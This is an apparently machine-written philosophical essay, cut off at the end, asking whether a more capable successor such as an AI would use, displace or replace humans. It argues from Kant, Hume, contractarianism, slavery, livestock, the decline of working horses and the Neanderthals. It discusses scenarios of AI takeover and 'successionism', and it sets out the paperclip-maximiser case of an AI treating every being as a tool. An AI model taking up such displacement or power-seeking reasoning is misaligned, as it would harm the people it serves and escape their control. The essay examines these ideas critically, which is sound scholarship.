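# Whether a more capable successor could treat humans as instruments, and what that means for human moral status and the ethics of replacement

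## What is being asked, and the concepts it needs

Humans are the dominant agents on Earth in the sense that they have more say than any other animal over what happens to its land, its other species and its future. A successor is an agent or population, more capable than humans, that takes over this position. It might be an artificial intelligence, a population of radically enhanced humans or some other kind of being. Philosophers, and lately people who build AI systems, have asked what a successor would do with humans, whether that could be right, and whether a world without humans might even be an improvement. Humans already hold this kind of power over other species and have often held it over one another, so the worry has clear precedents.

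Take a being as far above humans in capability as humans are above horses. It plans further ahead than any human can follow, and no army or parliament can stop it. Now it has to decide what to do with eight billion people. It could put them to work, as people put horses to the plough. It could keep some because it likes them, or fence off a region and leave them to it, or clear them away because they stand on ground it wants. It could also deal with them as parties whose agreement it needs. Four separate questions arise about this being:

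1. Would it use humans?
2. Would it have reason to?
3. Would it be right to?
4. Would a world with such beings in humanity's place be a better one?

Predicting what the being would do differs from working out what it has reason to do, because agents do not always do what they have reason to do. A farmer who owns a tractor may go on ploughing with horses for years out of habit, even though he would call the waste foolish himself. A successor might likewise use humans to no purpose, or overlook a use that would have served it well. "Reason" here means reason given what the being wants. Immanuel Kant held that every rational being must treat humanity as an end and never merely as a means, which would rule out some uses of humans by reason alone, but that claim needs an argument and does not follow from the meaning of the word.

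Having a reason to do something does not make it right either. A mugger who wants $100 has a reason to point a gun at a passer-by, since doing so will get him the money, but nobody thinks this reason makes the threat permissible.

The right act also doesn't always lead to the better outcome. Suppose that a surgeon could save five patients by killing one unwilling person for his organs. *Treating Persons as Means*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that Kant's followers hold that she may not, even if killing him would do the most good. If they are right, the surgeon acts rightly in sparing him, even though five people die instead of one. Likewise, a successor could wrong every human it displaced and still leave behind a world that contained more good. The simplest consequentialists judge an act only by whether its results are better than those of any alternative, so they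 would deny that an act with the best results could be wrong. But even they would have to compare replacement with every alternative. A world of successors alone might be better than the present one but worse than a world that humans and successors shared.

### Value as a means and value as an end

A working horse is good because it pulls the plough. Ploughing is good because it produces grain, and grain is good because it feeds people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) uses a chain of this kind to separate two sorts of value. The chain has to end with something good for its own sake, which has final value, and everything earlier in the chain is good because it leads to that. The horse has instrumental value, the value a thing has because of what it brings about.

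If something is valuable only as a means to an end (instrumental value), nothing of value is lost when that end is reached without it. A successor that valued humans only for their work would have no reason to regret losing them once it had machines that did the work better.

Philosophers also differ on how to count a thing's effects when judging its instrumental value. Some would call a thing with a good effect and a worse bad effect both instrumentally good and instrumentally bad, while others would call it good only if its effects are good on the whole. Still others count what a thing prevents, so an aspirin is instrumentally good even if all it does is stop a pain. These differences would matter in practice for humans under a successor. A human workforce may do useful work but use more resources than it produces. Even if it does no useful work, keeping it content may still be worthwhile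 if that prevents sabotage.

Many philosophers say "intrinsic" where others say "final". In *A Distinction in Value*, Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999) describe a reason to keep the words apart. Intrinsic value depends on a thing's internal properties, whereas final value is the value it has as an end. The distinction may matter here, though they grant that it seems to make no difference from a traditional point of view. A successor might value humans for their own sake because they made it, which is a fact about their history rather than their internal properties. Christine Korsgaard has suggested that even a beautifully enamelled frying pan can be good for its own sake. On W. D. Ross's older view, the value would lie instead in the fact that the pan plays a certain role in someone's life. If Ross's treatment of the pan carried over to humans, a successor could honour the fact that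 humans had made it without needing any of them to stay alive.

"Better" can also mean better for someone or better for the world. Good health is good for John, even if he is a villain and the world is no better for it. A transition could be good for the successors and bad for humans, and whether it had made the world better would still be an open question.

### Using someone and merely using someone

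Someone who hires a plumber uses him to get a pipe mended, and this is not wrong, because the plumber sets his price and can turn the job down. Someone who locks the plumber in a cellar and makes him mend pipes for the rest of his life also wants pipes mended, but treats him merely as a means, that is, without the regard due to a being who has ends of his own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* compares a horse with a taxi driver. People may use either for transport, but the driver's humanity limits how they may use him, and paying an agreed price respects that limit.

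On one account that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, an agent uses someone only if she intends that person's presence or participation to help her reach her goal. An usher who shoves a spectator aside to catch a child falling through a balcony railing does not use the spectator, who is just in the way. Likewise, a successor that cleared humans off land it wanted, or poisoned them as a by-product of its industry, would not be using them. It could still do them a terrible wrong, and Kant's principle allows for that, because it commands everyone to treat humanity always as an end as well; he thought a person could violate it by contempt alone. But a ban on merely using people would not by itself rule out either act, so concluding that a successor would not use humans would give little reassurance about how it would treat them.

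Philosophers disagree about when using someone becomes merely using them. Onora O'Neill holds that it does when the person could not have consented, as when a threat or a lie leaves them unable to avert what is happening by refusing. By this test, the man in the cellar is merely used. But so is a collapsed jogger who receives CPR from a passer-by, since he cannot refuse either, and that seems absurd. Other philosophers ask whether the person actually consented. Suppose a rich man offers to pay for a poor woman's children to attend excellent schools if she will serve as his personal slave. She understands the offer and agrees without being threatened. Some philosophers find it implausible that her agreement means he is not merely using her. A successor could routinely make offers like this. If it could easily cure most diseases, it could get people to consent to almost anything in exchange,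 and their consent would be very weak evidence that it was treating them well.

By Derek Parfit's rough definition, we use someone merely as a means if we use them while regarding them as a tool, to be treated in whatever way works best. He imagines a gangster who regards a barista this way but only buys a coffee from them, which doesn't seem wrong. A more capable successor might regard humans the same way, and they might have no complaint about anything it did for as long as treating them decently happened to suit it.

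Kant thought that merely using someone is always wrong. Some philosophers would allow it when using one person, who has no chance to refuse, saves a million people from nuclear war. A large enough population of successors could try to claim the same exception.

### Whose interests count

All of this supposes that a successor can wrong humans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* defines a being as having moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. A dog has some moral status if there is a reason not to hurt it that comes from the dog and not from its owner's feelings. Full moral status brings a very strong presumption against killing the being, experimenting on it or making it suffer, even to save several others like it. Some philosophers add strong reasons to aid it and treat it fairly. People commonly attribute full moral status to human adults,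 infants and people with severe cognitive impairments.

These reasons are impartial, meaning they apply to every moral agent, including an "intelligent Martian". So humans who have full moral status do not lose it when a more intelligent being appears, and a successor that is a moral agent has as much reason as anyone else not to enslave them. A successor that could not grasp moral reasons would do no wrong. However, a successor could treat humans well without recognising that they have any moral status. Kant's remarks on animals can be read as saying that cruelty to them is bad because it may make people cruel to each other. A successor might similarly be kind to humans to maintain good habits among its own kind, rather than for the humans' sake.

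Many philosophers tie full moral status to being a person, which they distinguish from being human. A person is a being with the capacities that, on these theories, give full status, usually rational and moral agency. Philosophers disagree about which capacities those are. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* (2021), the opening chapter of an Oxford collection, lists candidates including the ability to will, future-oriented planning, self-awareness and the capacity to care. It also makes the fair objection that using personhood as the criterion only replaces the problem of who has full status with the equally hard problem of who is a person. Neanderthals may have been persons, apes may be borderline cases, and some future machines could qualify. Michael Tooley has argued that human infants are not persons.

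"Full" moral status need not mean the highest possible status. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* uses the term while leaving open whether any being could rank higher. Nicholas Agar calls such hypothetical beings post-persons.

### Which successors, and why those

Writers choose their imagined successor to suit what they want to test. Enhanced humans, with telepathy or an IQ above 200, have the same origins as other humans, so they can be used to test whether having more of whatever gives humans their moral status would give them a higher status. Jeff McMahan changes the species instead. His "superchimp" is a chimpanzee that has acquired the mind of a ten-year-old child, perhaps through gene editing. Intuitively, it deserves what the child deserves, which counts against the view that only members of a cognitively sophisticated species can have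 full moral status.

AI systems strain that idea further, because they belong to no species. They also make it hard to count individuals. In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines a "fission-fusion monster" that can split into a hundred copies whenever it likes and later merge again. If every person counts equally, the monster might be due one share of consideration or a hundred. He thinks there may be no determinate answer, which would be awkward if the monster and ordinary humans wanted the same things. He also asks whether minds that surpass human ones as far as human minds surpass a sea turtle's could have some morally important capacity that no human can conceive of.

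Hypothetical aliens are useful for this question mainly because they have no history with humans. Humans didn't make or raise them, so they owe humans no gratitude, and any moral reason they have to spare humans must come from what humans are. The case of an AI system is less clear, because humans built it and might claim that it owes them something for that.

### Replacement, loss of primacy and coexistence

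The transition could take several forms. After a replacement, successors exist and humans no longer do. This could happen without violence if people stopped having children, or gradually altered themselves until no humans remained. After a loss of primacy, humans still exist but no longer steer the world. Coexistence is any future in which humans and successors both live on, whoever is in charge. It could be a human zoo, a comfortable retirement under benevolent machines, or a partnership of equals.

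Successionism is the view that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for artificial successors to take humanity's place or its control of the future. In 2026 Rudolf Laine, a critic of successionism, distinguished two levels of the view. "Control" successionism holds that human decisions and judgements should not steer the future. "Experiential" successionism holds that a universe with no humans or other organic life, only AIs having experiences, would have moral worth and could be better than a more human future. Laine finds a mild version of the control view entirely reasonable, since AIs might be provably incorruptible, which could make new forms of government possible. But he objects to the idea that humans should make no choices or judgements at all, even about their own lives.

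The control view concerns loss of primacy, and the experiential view concerns replacement. A person can hold either without the other. Someone might want machines to govern because humans would live better under them, which requires that humans still exist. Someone else might grant that a universe of happy AIs would be good but insist that humans get to decide whether to make way for it.

Laine's experiential successionist assumes that the AIs feel something, but they might not. A successor needs only capability, so it could put eight billion people to work, for reasons that are good by its own standards, without having any experiences. A Cambridge University Press chapter on *moral status* holds that only beings with interests have such status, and that paintings and cars lack it because they have no interests. Nothing goes well or badly for a car. A system that pursues goals with great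 skill but feels nothing is a harder case. Events can help or hinder it, but perhaps not in a way that matters to anyone.

The answer does not affect whether such a being would use humans, but it matters a great deal to whether a world of such beings would be better than a human one. G. E. Moore proposed to test for final value by imagining a thing in complete isolation and asking whether its existence would be good. A planet of unfeeling successors, with every human and animal gone, is close to that thought experiment. Hedonists, who count pleasure as the only final good, have to say that the planet contains nothing good, however much its inhabitants build or discover. Moore found hedonism incredible because it gives no independent weight to knowledge, love and the enjoyment of beauty. Yet his own example of something with great value was the consciousness of a beautiful object, and he thought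 the object itself had comparatively little value, if any.

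## What history shows about how the strong use the weak

The commonest reason for expecting a successor to use humans is that humans have so often used whoever was weaker than they were. Written out, the argument is short:

1. More capable groups have usually used less capable ones as means.
2. A successor would be more capable than humans.
3. So a successor would probably use humans.

The argument is inductive, so true premises would make its conclusion likely but not certain. Premise 2 is true by the definition of a successor. The argument therefore depends on whether premise 1 is true and whether a successor would be enough like the groups that premise covers. The historian Yuval Noah Harari gives a modern version in *Homo Deus* (2016). He tells readers who wonder how superintelligent cyborgs might treat ordinary people to look at how people treat less intelligent animals. He grants that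 the analogy is imperfect but thinks it is the best one people can observe rather than imagine. Some people add that humans who eat animals could hardly object to similar treatment, but this moral claim doesn't help predict how a successor would behave.

### People as tools

In *Politics*, Aristotle wrote that a ship's pilot uses both lifeless instruments, such as the rudder, and living ones, such as the look-out man. He considered a slave a living instrument who belonged wholly to his master. He believed some people were slaves by nature, because they had enough reason to follow someone else's thinking but not enough to think for themselves. He observed that people used slaves and tame animals in much the same way, since both served with their bodies, and he thought both were better off with a master.

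Aristotle also wrote that if some men surpassed others in body as much as statues of the gods surpass men, everyone would agree that the inferior men should be slaves to the superior ones, and that superiority of soul should count for even more. But he admitted that nobody can see a soul, and that nature often fails to match free souls with free bodies. Greek armies enslaved the people they defeated, however well those people could reason, and Aristotle reported that some of his contemporaries thought slavery rested on convention alone and was therefore unjust. His argument fits a more capable successor better than it fitted the Greeks, because a successor might really stand as far above humans as he imagined. But even a gap that wide would not prove his assumption that the superior ought to be masters.

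The Atlantic slave trade applied the same idea on an enormous scale. SlaveVoyages' *Trans-Atlantic Slave Trade*, a database historians built from shipping records, estimates that slavers took 12,521,337 Africans on board between 1501 and 1866. About 10.7 million of them reached land, according to SlaveVoyages (2008), an essay on the database's methods that also mentions a rival estimate of 15.4 million departures. Officials in the early Spanish and Portuguese colonies counted these arrivals in a unit called the *pieza de Indias*, which stood for the price of one man in his prime. A woman counted as 0.8 of a unit and a child as half. According to the same essay, Europeans who thought about the matter at all just over two centuries ago saw no moral difference between shipping Africans and shipping textiles or wheat.

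People still force others to work. ILO, Walk Free and IOM's *Global Estimates of Modern Slavery* (2022) estimates that 27.6 million people were in forced labour on any given day in 2021. It defines forced labour as work that a person has not volunteered for and does under threat of a penalty. The total is more than twice the number of people slavers shipped across the Atlantic in three and a half centuries, though the world population is now far larger, and 3.5 people in every thousand are affected. It was also 2.7 million higher than in 2016. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) still relies on these estimates and gives figures of 17.3 million people in forced labour in the private economy and $63.9 billion a year in illegal profits, or roughly $3,700 per person.

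The most common way to hold someone in forced labour is to withhold their wages, so that leaving means losing what they have earned. Adult migrants are more than three times as likely as other adult workers to be in forced labour, and Human Rights Watch points to recruitment debts, visas that tie a worker to one employer and the fear of deportation. Employers who use forced labour have power over their workers, but nothing suggests that they differ in ability. This counts against premise 1, which is about capability.

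### Animals

Humans really are more capable than the animals they use, and they use them in far larger numbers. People slaughtered 87.9 billion land animals for food in 2024, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026). Faunalytics is an advocacy research group, but it takes its counts from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Such totals leave out the male chicks that egg producers kill, according to Our World in Data's *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year*. The news site Green Queen reports an estimate that about three quarters of farmed land animals live on factory farms.

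Statisticians record fish by weight, so estimating the number of individuals means dividing the total by a rough average weight per fish. Mood, Lara and colleagues (2023) used this method in *Estimating global numbers of farmed fishes killed for food annually* to estimate that 124 billion farmed fish were killed in 2019, with a range of 78 to 171 billion. In *Estimating global numbers of fishes caught from the wild annually*, Mood and Brooke (2024) estimated that 1.1 to 2.2 trillion wild fish are caught each year.

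Humans have used more animals as they have grown richer and better equipped. According to Plant Based News, they killed 8.6 billion land animals for food in 1961, fewer than three per person. In 2024 they killed about eleven per person. People also find uses for creatures they once left alone. *Forecasting farmed animal numbers in 2033* projects that the number of animals killed for food or feed will rise from 1.6 trillion in 2023 to 5.9 trillion in 2033, mostly because of insect farming, though its estimate for the additional insects alone ranges from 1.7 to 13.3 trillion.

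### Butler's horse

In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, who was then farming sheep in New Zealand, published a letter called "Darwin among the Machines" in a Christchurch newspaper. He proposed that people were building their own successors and would become the inferior race, standing to machines as horses and dogs stand to people. Butler expected people to be fairly comfortable in this position. He claimed that people treat their livestock kindly on the whole, and that machines would have the same reason to be kind, because they would need people to feed them, repair them and help them reproduce. He thought the extinction of humanity would harm the machines at least as much as the British would be harmed if every other animal in Britain died at once and all foreign trade stopped. Machines were already helping to make other machines, and Butler accepted that they might one day do so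 alone, but he thought that day was very remote. The letter nevertheless ended by calling for the destruction of every machine.

In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), the people of an imaginary country have destroyed every machine that came into use in the previous 271 years, because one of their scholars persuaded them that machines were evolving much faster than animals or plants ever had. He did not expect humans to resist the machines, because he thought most people would accept any arrangement that gave them better food and clothing for less money. Another scholar argued that machines were only extra limbs for the human body, but the first scholar's view prevailed.

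Butler's comfort depended on machines continuing to need people. The decline of working horses shows what can happen when such a need ends. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules on its farms at the peak in the late 1910s. By 1960, after farmers had bought tractors and trucks, it had about 3 million. In Britain, according to the economic historian Gregory Clark's *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), the number of working horses peaked at 3.25 million in 1901 and had fallen below 2 million by 1924. Horses had worked alongside steam engines for more than a century before the decline, and their numbers had grown. Then the internal combustion engine took over the jobs that steam had left them. Clark points out that every horse could still have found work at some price, but that price no longer covered its feed.

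When owners no longer needed their horses, they sold many for slaughter and bred fewer foals, though nobody was using horses more harshly than before. A horse in a coal mine had a miserable life because people used it, but its usefulness was also the reason they fed it. For humans under a successor, losing their usefulness would therefore be a separate danger from being used, and in some ways the opposite one. Aristotle came close to seeing this when he wrote that masters would not want slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves, but he did not say what masters would then do with the slaves they had.

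Horses survived because people like riding and racing them. The American Horse Council counted more than 6 million in the United States in 2023, although the older figures cover only farms and are not strictly comparable. So a species can survive after it stops being useful if the stronger party happens to be fond of it. Unlike horses, humans might also have property to live on. Economists have tried to model when human labour would stop being worth its cost.

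### The Neanderthals

The Neanderthals are the closest known example of one kind of human being replaced by another. They disappeared about 40,000 years ago, after living in Europe and western Asia for hundreds of thousands of years. Tom Higham and colleagues (2014) redated material from some 40 sites and found that Neanderthals and modern humans had overlapped in Europe for 2,600 to 5,400 years. The two groups had children together, and most people whose ancestors lived outside Africa still carry a little Neanderthal DNA.

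Modern humans may have replaced the Neanderthals without being cleverer. In *Neandertal Demise*, Paola Villa and Wil Roebroeks (2014) reviewed the archaeological evidence, including hunting methods, weapons, diet and the use of symbols, and found that it did not support the idea that Neanderthals were inferior. Oren Kolodny and Marcus Feldman (2017) built a model in which neither group had any advantage, and a small, steady migration out of Africa was still enough for modern humans to replace the Neanderthals. Krist Vaesen and colleagues (2019) left modern humans out of their simulations and found that inbreeding and chance changes in births and deaths could have wiped out a population as small as the Neanderthals'.

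These models show only what could have happened, and modern humans may still have had some decisive advantage. But even if capability did decide the outcome, the case would give little support to the inductive argument, because it would be an example of replacement rather than use. Nobody has found evidence that modern humans put Neanderthals to work.

### Abolition and animal protection

Some of the strong have stopped using the weak while they still had the power to continue. Britain abolished its slave trade in 1807 and slavery in its empire in 1833, as SlaveVoyages records, and slavery ended in Cuba in 1886 and in Brazil in 1888. If Britain gave up slavery because it was wrong, a successor might come to the same view about using humans. But if Britain gave it up because it was no longer profitable, a successor would have a reason to keep using humans for as long as they were profitable.

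Eric Williams, a historian who later became the first prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain's turn against slavery had economic causes. He held that slavery had helped to finance British industry, but that the West Indian sugar colonies declined after the American Revolution and industrial capitalists no longer wanted to protect them. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the colonies had not declined before 1807. He argued that the slave system was still growing and valuable when Parliament acted against it under pressure from a mass petition campaign.

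SlaveVoyages' estimates support Drescher on this point. British ships took about 749,000 Africans on board in the last quarter of the eighteenth century, or 30,000 a year, and another 284,000 after 1800. If nearly all of the later voyages took place before the ban took hold at the end of 1807, that makes about 40,000 a year, more than the average for any earlier quarter-century. But a busy trade does not prove that the plantations were thriving, and later defenders of Williams, such as David Beck Ryden, argue that a glut of sugar had cut the planters' profits by 1807.

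Christopher Leslie Brown's *Moral Capital* (2006) complicates the moral explanation. Many people in Britain had disliked slavery for decades without doing anything about it. Brown argues that the American Revolution changed this, because the two sides accused each other of hypocrisy about liberty, and opposing the slave trade became a way to display virtue. Many campaigners also cared about their own souls or Britain's reputation. If Brown is right, moral disapproval did help to end a profitable practice, but only once other motives led people to act on it. A successor that thought it wrong to use humans might therefore still use them for a long time.

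Abolition was also slow, and it depended on resistance by the enslaved as well as the conscience of the strong. Portuguese and Brazilian ships embarked about 1.3 million Africans between 1826 and 1850. When Parliament freed the slaves in the colonies, it paid their owners £20 million in compensation and paid the freed people nothing. In Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, enslaved people overthrew their masters. Captives rebelled on at least a tenth of slave voyages, according to the historian John Harris. These rebellions rarely succeeded, but they forced slavers to pay for larger crews and send out fewer ships. By some scholars' estimates, this spared about a million people.

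Governments are still trying to enforce abolition. From 14 December 2027, the European Union will ban products of forced labour from its market. Prothom Alo's *UN urges global action to end modern slavery in all its forms* reports that, on the centenary of the 1926 Slavery Convention, the UN called freedom from slavery a universal right and acknowledged that millions of people still do not have it.

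Animals cannot petition or plan a revolt, so any protection they get comes from humans. The British Parliament passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822, eleven years before it abolished colonial slavery. The EU's treaties now recognise animals as sentient beings, and the EU has banned barren battery cages for hens since 2012. But such laws mostly regulate how people use animals and only occasionally forbid a use altogether. The number of land animals that people kill for food grew tenfold during the decades when many of these protections appeared. A successor could likewise adopt humane rules for the humans it uses while using more of them every year.

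### How well the pattern carries over

The inductive argument relies on a biased sample. Slaves and livestock are in it because somebody used them, so these examples inevitably show the stronger party using the weaker one. A test of premise 1 would have to include all the groups that have met a more capable one. Humans are more capable than every other species on Earth, and they put very few of them to work. In *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), Jared Diamond counts 148 species of large plant-eating or omnivorous wild land mammals, of which people domesticated 14. People hunted many of the others, which is also a kind of use, but a great many species have just lost their habitat to farms and cities or gone largely unnoticed. If humans were to a successor what a typical wild species is to humans, the successor would be more likely to take their land and pay them little attention than to use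 them, and that could be worse for humans than domestication.

The examples are also less independent than they look, because humans do the using in every one. We can learn a great deal about our own species from the slaughter of billions of chickens and the enslavement of millions of people, but both are weak evidence about how a different kind of agent would behave.

Enslavers and enslaved also had nearly the same abilities. The enslavers' advantage came from ships, guns, laws and organisation, and they wanted slaves because a slave could do almost anything a free worker could. In *From Slaves to Synths*, Chesterman (2026) mentions the Roman *peculium*, an arrangement under which a slave had no legal personality but could act as more than his master's agent. This was useful to a master only if his slave could reason and bargain about as well as he could. A successor far beyond human ability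 might find few tasks that humans did well enough to be worth assigning to them, so the history of slavery may lead us to overestimate how much it would want human workers.

But the same similarity helped people to escape slavery. They could fight, and they could argue in terms their oppressors understood, as Olaudah Equiano did in his 1789 autobiography. Chesterman, a legal scholar, describes how slaves, women and indigenous peoples gained legal rights through moral and political struggle, and calls personhood "a political achievement". He warns that comparing AI systems with emancipated slaves is "powerful but perilous", since it can blur the difference between feeling and simulating. He also suggests that the question may one day be whether AI will recognise humans. Humans could at least speak to a successor, as chickens cannot speak to a farmer, but they might have no way to make it listen.

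A successor's motives might also differ from human ones. People kill chickens because they like the taste of meat. ILO, Walk Free and IOM attribute 23% of forced labour to commercial sexual exploitation. A machine that does not eat and has no sexual desires would have neither motive, and it might not want servants as a sign of rank. Enhanced humans could keep all of these desires, so history is a better guide to their behaviour than to an AI system's. But even a machine could have a motive to use humans, because an agent with almost any goal may have a use for labour if it takes few enough resources to obtain.

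Evolution gave humans sympathy as well as greed and cruelty, and the people who signed petitions against the slave trade drew on that sympathy. A successor designed without greed and cruelty might also lack sympathy. It would then have no craving to use humans, but any restraint would have to come from its own interests or from moral reasons it could grasp without feeling anything for the people concerned.

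## Whether reason or morality would restrain a more powerful agent

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), the philosopher David Hume imagined a species that lived among humans and could reason, but was so weak in body and mind that it could never resist them or make them feel the effects of its resentment. He thought humans would have a duty to treat these creatures gently, but that no rule of justice would apply. The creatures could not own anything, since they would have to give up whatever humans wanted, and only human kindness would limit what humans did to them.

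Hume reached this conclusion because he thought people have rules of justice only where the rules are useful. Nobody needs rules about who owns the air, because there is enough for everyone, and nobody blames a shipwrecked sailor for grabbing the nearest plank, whoever owns it. Rules about property become useful when goods are moderately scarce, people are moderately selfish, and everyone is roughly equal in power. Philosophers call these conditions the circumstances of justice. A farmer who leaves his neighbour's sheep alone gets something in return, because the neighbour could otherwise take his, but he gets nothing in return for leaving a bird's eggs alone.

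The philosopher Brian Barry pointed out that humans would themselves fit Hume's description if they met a species with far better technology. On Hume's view, a successor that took over all the world's farmland would not be stealing it, because humans would have no property to steal. Humans could call the successor cruel but not unjust. *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable* (Zagorac, 2015) reports that Barry thought Hume would have to say that justice was suspended even among humans. That seems to go too far, since humans would still need rules for sharing whatever the successor left them.

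The duty of gentle treatment would not protect humans very well. As Zagorac explains, Hume thought people could sympathise with anyone but mostly helped those close to them, and he regarded kindness to strangers as admirable rather than required. The strong would also decide what was good for the weak. Michael Ridge imagines space travellers who discover a less advanced people on a planet facing ecological disaster. The inhabitants refuse to leave, but the travellers move them anyway, out of kindness. A successor that followed Hume's rule perfectly could do the same to everyone on Earth.

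A more capable successor might feel no kindness toward humans. Hume held that reason only shows people how to get what they want, and that what they ultimately want depends on sentiment. A man exercises to stay healthy, and wants to be healthy because sickness is painful, but he can give no further reason for hating pain. Hume thought moral feeling came from human nature, so a being with a different nature could lack it without making any mistake in its reasoning. He compared the emperor Nero, who had his mother killed, with a young tree that outgrows its parent and destroys it. In both cases the offspring destroys its parent, but nobody thinks the tree is wicked. A successor that displaced humans without feeling anything about them would fall between these cases, because it could reason, as Nero could, but would have no more feeling for humans than the tree has for its parent.

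Baier (1980), in *Hume on Resentment*, reads Hume more charitably, taking him to mean that the weak cannot rely on rules that the strong make for their own benefit, although those rules might still protect the weak. Children, for example, have rights under laws they did not make. Successors could likewise give humans rights, though humans would have no say in what they were. Hume also warned that the strong can misjudge how strong they are. He wrote that Europeans' superiority over the peoples of the Americas had tempted them to think they could ignore justice, and even humanity. If humans could still sabotage a successor's power stations, they would not be as helpless as the creatures Hume described, and the successor would have a reason to reach an agreement with them.

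### Morality as a bargain

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier tried to derive all of morality from terms that self-interested agents would accept. His theory is a form of contractarianism, the view that moral rules get their authority from agreement. People can produce more together than apart, but each would do better still by cheating while the others keep their word. If everyone cheats, they all end up worse off than if they had all cooperated. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* explains, Gauthier concluded that it is rational to become the kind of agent that keeps agreements with others who do the same, because others will then trust it enough to cooperate.

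Gauthier also proposed a way to share the benefits. In his 2013 version, the parties work out what each would gain from an agreement as a fraction of the most it could gain from cooperating. They then choose the agreement that makes the smallest of these fractions as large as possible. Suppose a successor could produce 1,000 units of goods alone, humans could produce 10 alone, and they could produce 1,030 together. Cooperation adds 20 units, which is the most either party could gain, and Gauthier's rule gives each of them 10. The humans double what they have, while the successor gains only 1%. Being stronger doesn't get the successor a bigger share of the gains. But if working with humans added nothing, the successor would have no reason to agree to any rules with them.

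This example assumes that humans keep their 10 units if the talks fail, but a successor could take them. Gauthier ruled this out with a condition adapted from John Locke, that nobody may enter the bargain with advantages they gained by making others worse off. He argued that people don't willingly keep agreements that rest on coercion. In his story, masters free their slaves in exchange for a promise of continued service, then find that the freed slaves have no reason to keep it. But a successor that could supervise every human with almost no effort would not need them to keep promises voluntarily, so it could ignore this condition and lose little.

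Many philosophers reject contractarianism because it seems to exclude those who most need protection. Gauthier accepted that animals and some severely disabled people fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit. The same problem affects John Rawls's theory of justice, though it starts from a more Kantian idea of the person. Stark observes in *Contractarianism and cooperation* that Rawls kept Hume's idea that justice applies only among people of equal ability, which seems to leave out those who depend on others.

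Contractarians have several replies, and some would help humans under a successor more than others. Lawrence Becker argues that most disabled people can contribute with suitable support, and that everyone would gain from insurance for those who can't. But people buy such insurance because they might become disabled themselves, and a successor would not expect to become human. Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis argue that people who depend on others help build trust, which makes cooperation easier for everyone. A successor that had nothing to fear from humans would gain less from their trust.

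Andrew Cohen's reply is more promising for humans. Suppose that Bob will make an agreement with Jane only if she recognises that his dog, Rosko, has moral standing of its own. If she accepts, she has a duty to Rosko as well as to Bob. Humans could gain similar protection if some successors cared about them and the others needed those successors' cooperation. But Julia Tanner objects that such protection depends on what the contractors happen to care about. Bob might care about dogs and not cats, or stop caring about Rosko when the dog became a nuisance. *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* similarly accepts that mutual-advantage theories can protect the vulnerable but cannot guarantee that protection.

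Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, proposes that humans offer AI systems a social contract instead of trying to control them. She argues that control will fail because humans cannot keep their advantage over systems that surpass them in speed and intelligence. Losing that advantage is also a problem for the contract, because a purely self-interested system would have no reason to keep its side if humans could no longer help or hinder it. The contract would be safest if it gave humans something the systems continued to need.

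### Kant's argument from rational nature

Hume's helpless creatures could reason, and for Immanuel Kant this would have been enough to give them full protection. His rule against treating humanity merely as a means, which philosophers call the Formula of Humanity, comes from the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) and covers our own humanity as well as other people's. By "humanity" he meant the capacity to set ends and pursue them rationally, which other species might also have. His argument runs roughly as follows:

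1. If a moral command binds every rational being, whatever it happens to want, then something must have a worth that does not depend on anyone's wants.
2. The things people want do not have this kind of worth, because they would be worth nothing if nobody wanted them.
3. Every human necessarily regards their own existence as an end in itself.
4. Every other rational being regards its own existence in the same way and for the same reason.
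5. So rational nature is an end in itself, and nobody may treat it merely as a means.

Strength plays no part in this argument. Kant held that the moral law binds all rational beings, not only humans, so a successor that could reason would be obliged to obey it, and humans would have its protection. (Whether successors could rank so far above humans that this protection weakened is a separate question.) But the argument depends heavily on what each being must think of itself, and Kant called step 4 a postulate that he would justify later.

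Christine Korsgaard offered a fuller argument in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). Suppose a woman wants to learn the cello. She can step back from this desire and ask whether it gives her a reason to act. If she decides that it does, she treats learning the cello as worthwhile. Korsgaard holds that it is worthwhile because it matters to the woman, who can accept this as a reason only if she thinks that she herself matters. She might say that she matters as a musician or as a mother. But she needs such roles only because she is a being who needs reasons to act, and this is what Korsgaard means by the woman's humanity. So she must value her humanity in order to value anything. Korsgaard then argues that reasons are public, like the meanings of words, so the woman cannot treat her own humanity as a source of reasons and ignore everyone else's.

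Critics have attacked nearly every step of Korsgaard's argument. Rae Langton argues that something can give value to other things without having value itself. G. A. Cohen imagines a Mafioso who has reflected on his life and sincerely endorses a code of strength and honour. Why this man should find that he values his victims' humanity is unclear. Korsgaard replies that he would if he reflected far enough, but a critic who doubts her argument will also doubt this reply.

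An artificial successor could be harder to persuade than the Mafioso. A standard example in discussions of AI risk is a system whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It values its own reasoning only as a way to get more paperclips, and it would melt itself down if that produced more of them. It does not think that paperclips matter because they matter to it, so its reasons for thinking its work worth doing don't include its own importance. It could even accept that it should regard all rational beings in the same way, since it already regards them all, including itself, as tools for making paperclips.

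Korsgaard could reply that this system is not really an agent, because it cannot step back from its goal and ask whether to pursue it. But denying that it is an agent would not make humans any safer. In "Agency, Shmagency" (2006), David Enoch imagines a "shmagent", a being very like an agent but without whatever commitment agency is supposed to involve, and asks why it should care that it is not an agent. Defenders of views like Korsgaard's answer that nobody who asks for reasons can opt out of agency. Enoch thinks this is not enough, because someone forced to play chess may still have no reason to try to win.

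The argument might have more influence on enhanced humans, because they would probably start out valuing their own lives and choices, as other humans do. It would then give them a reason to be consistent and respect everyone else's. But Kant knew that humans often ignore such reasons, and enhanced humans could too.

### Intelligence and goals
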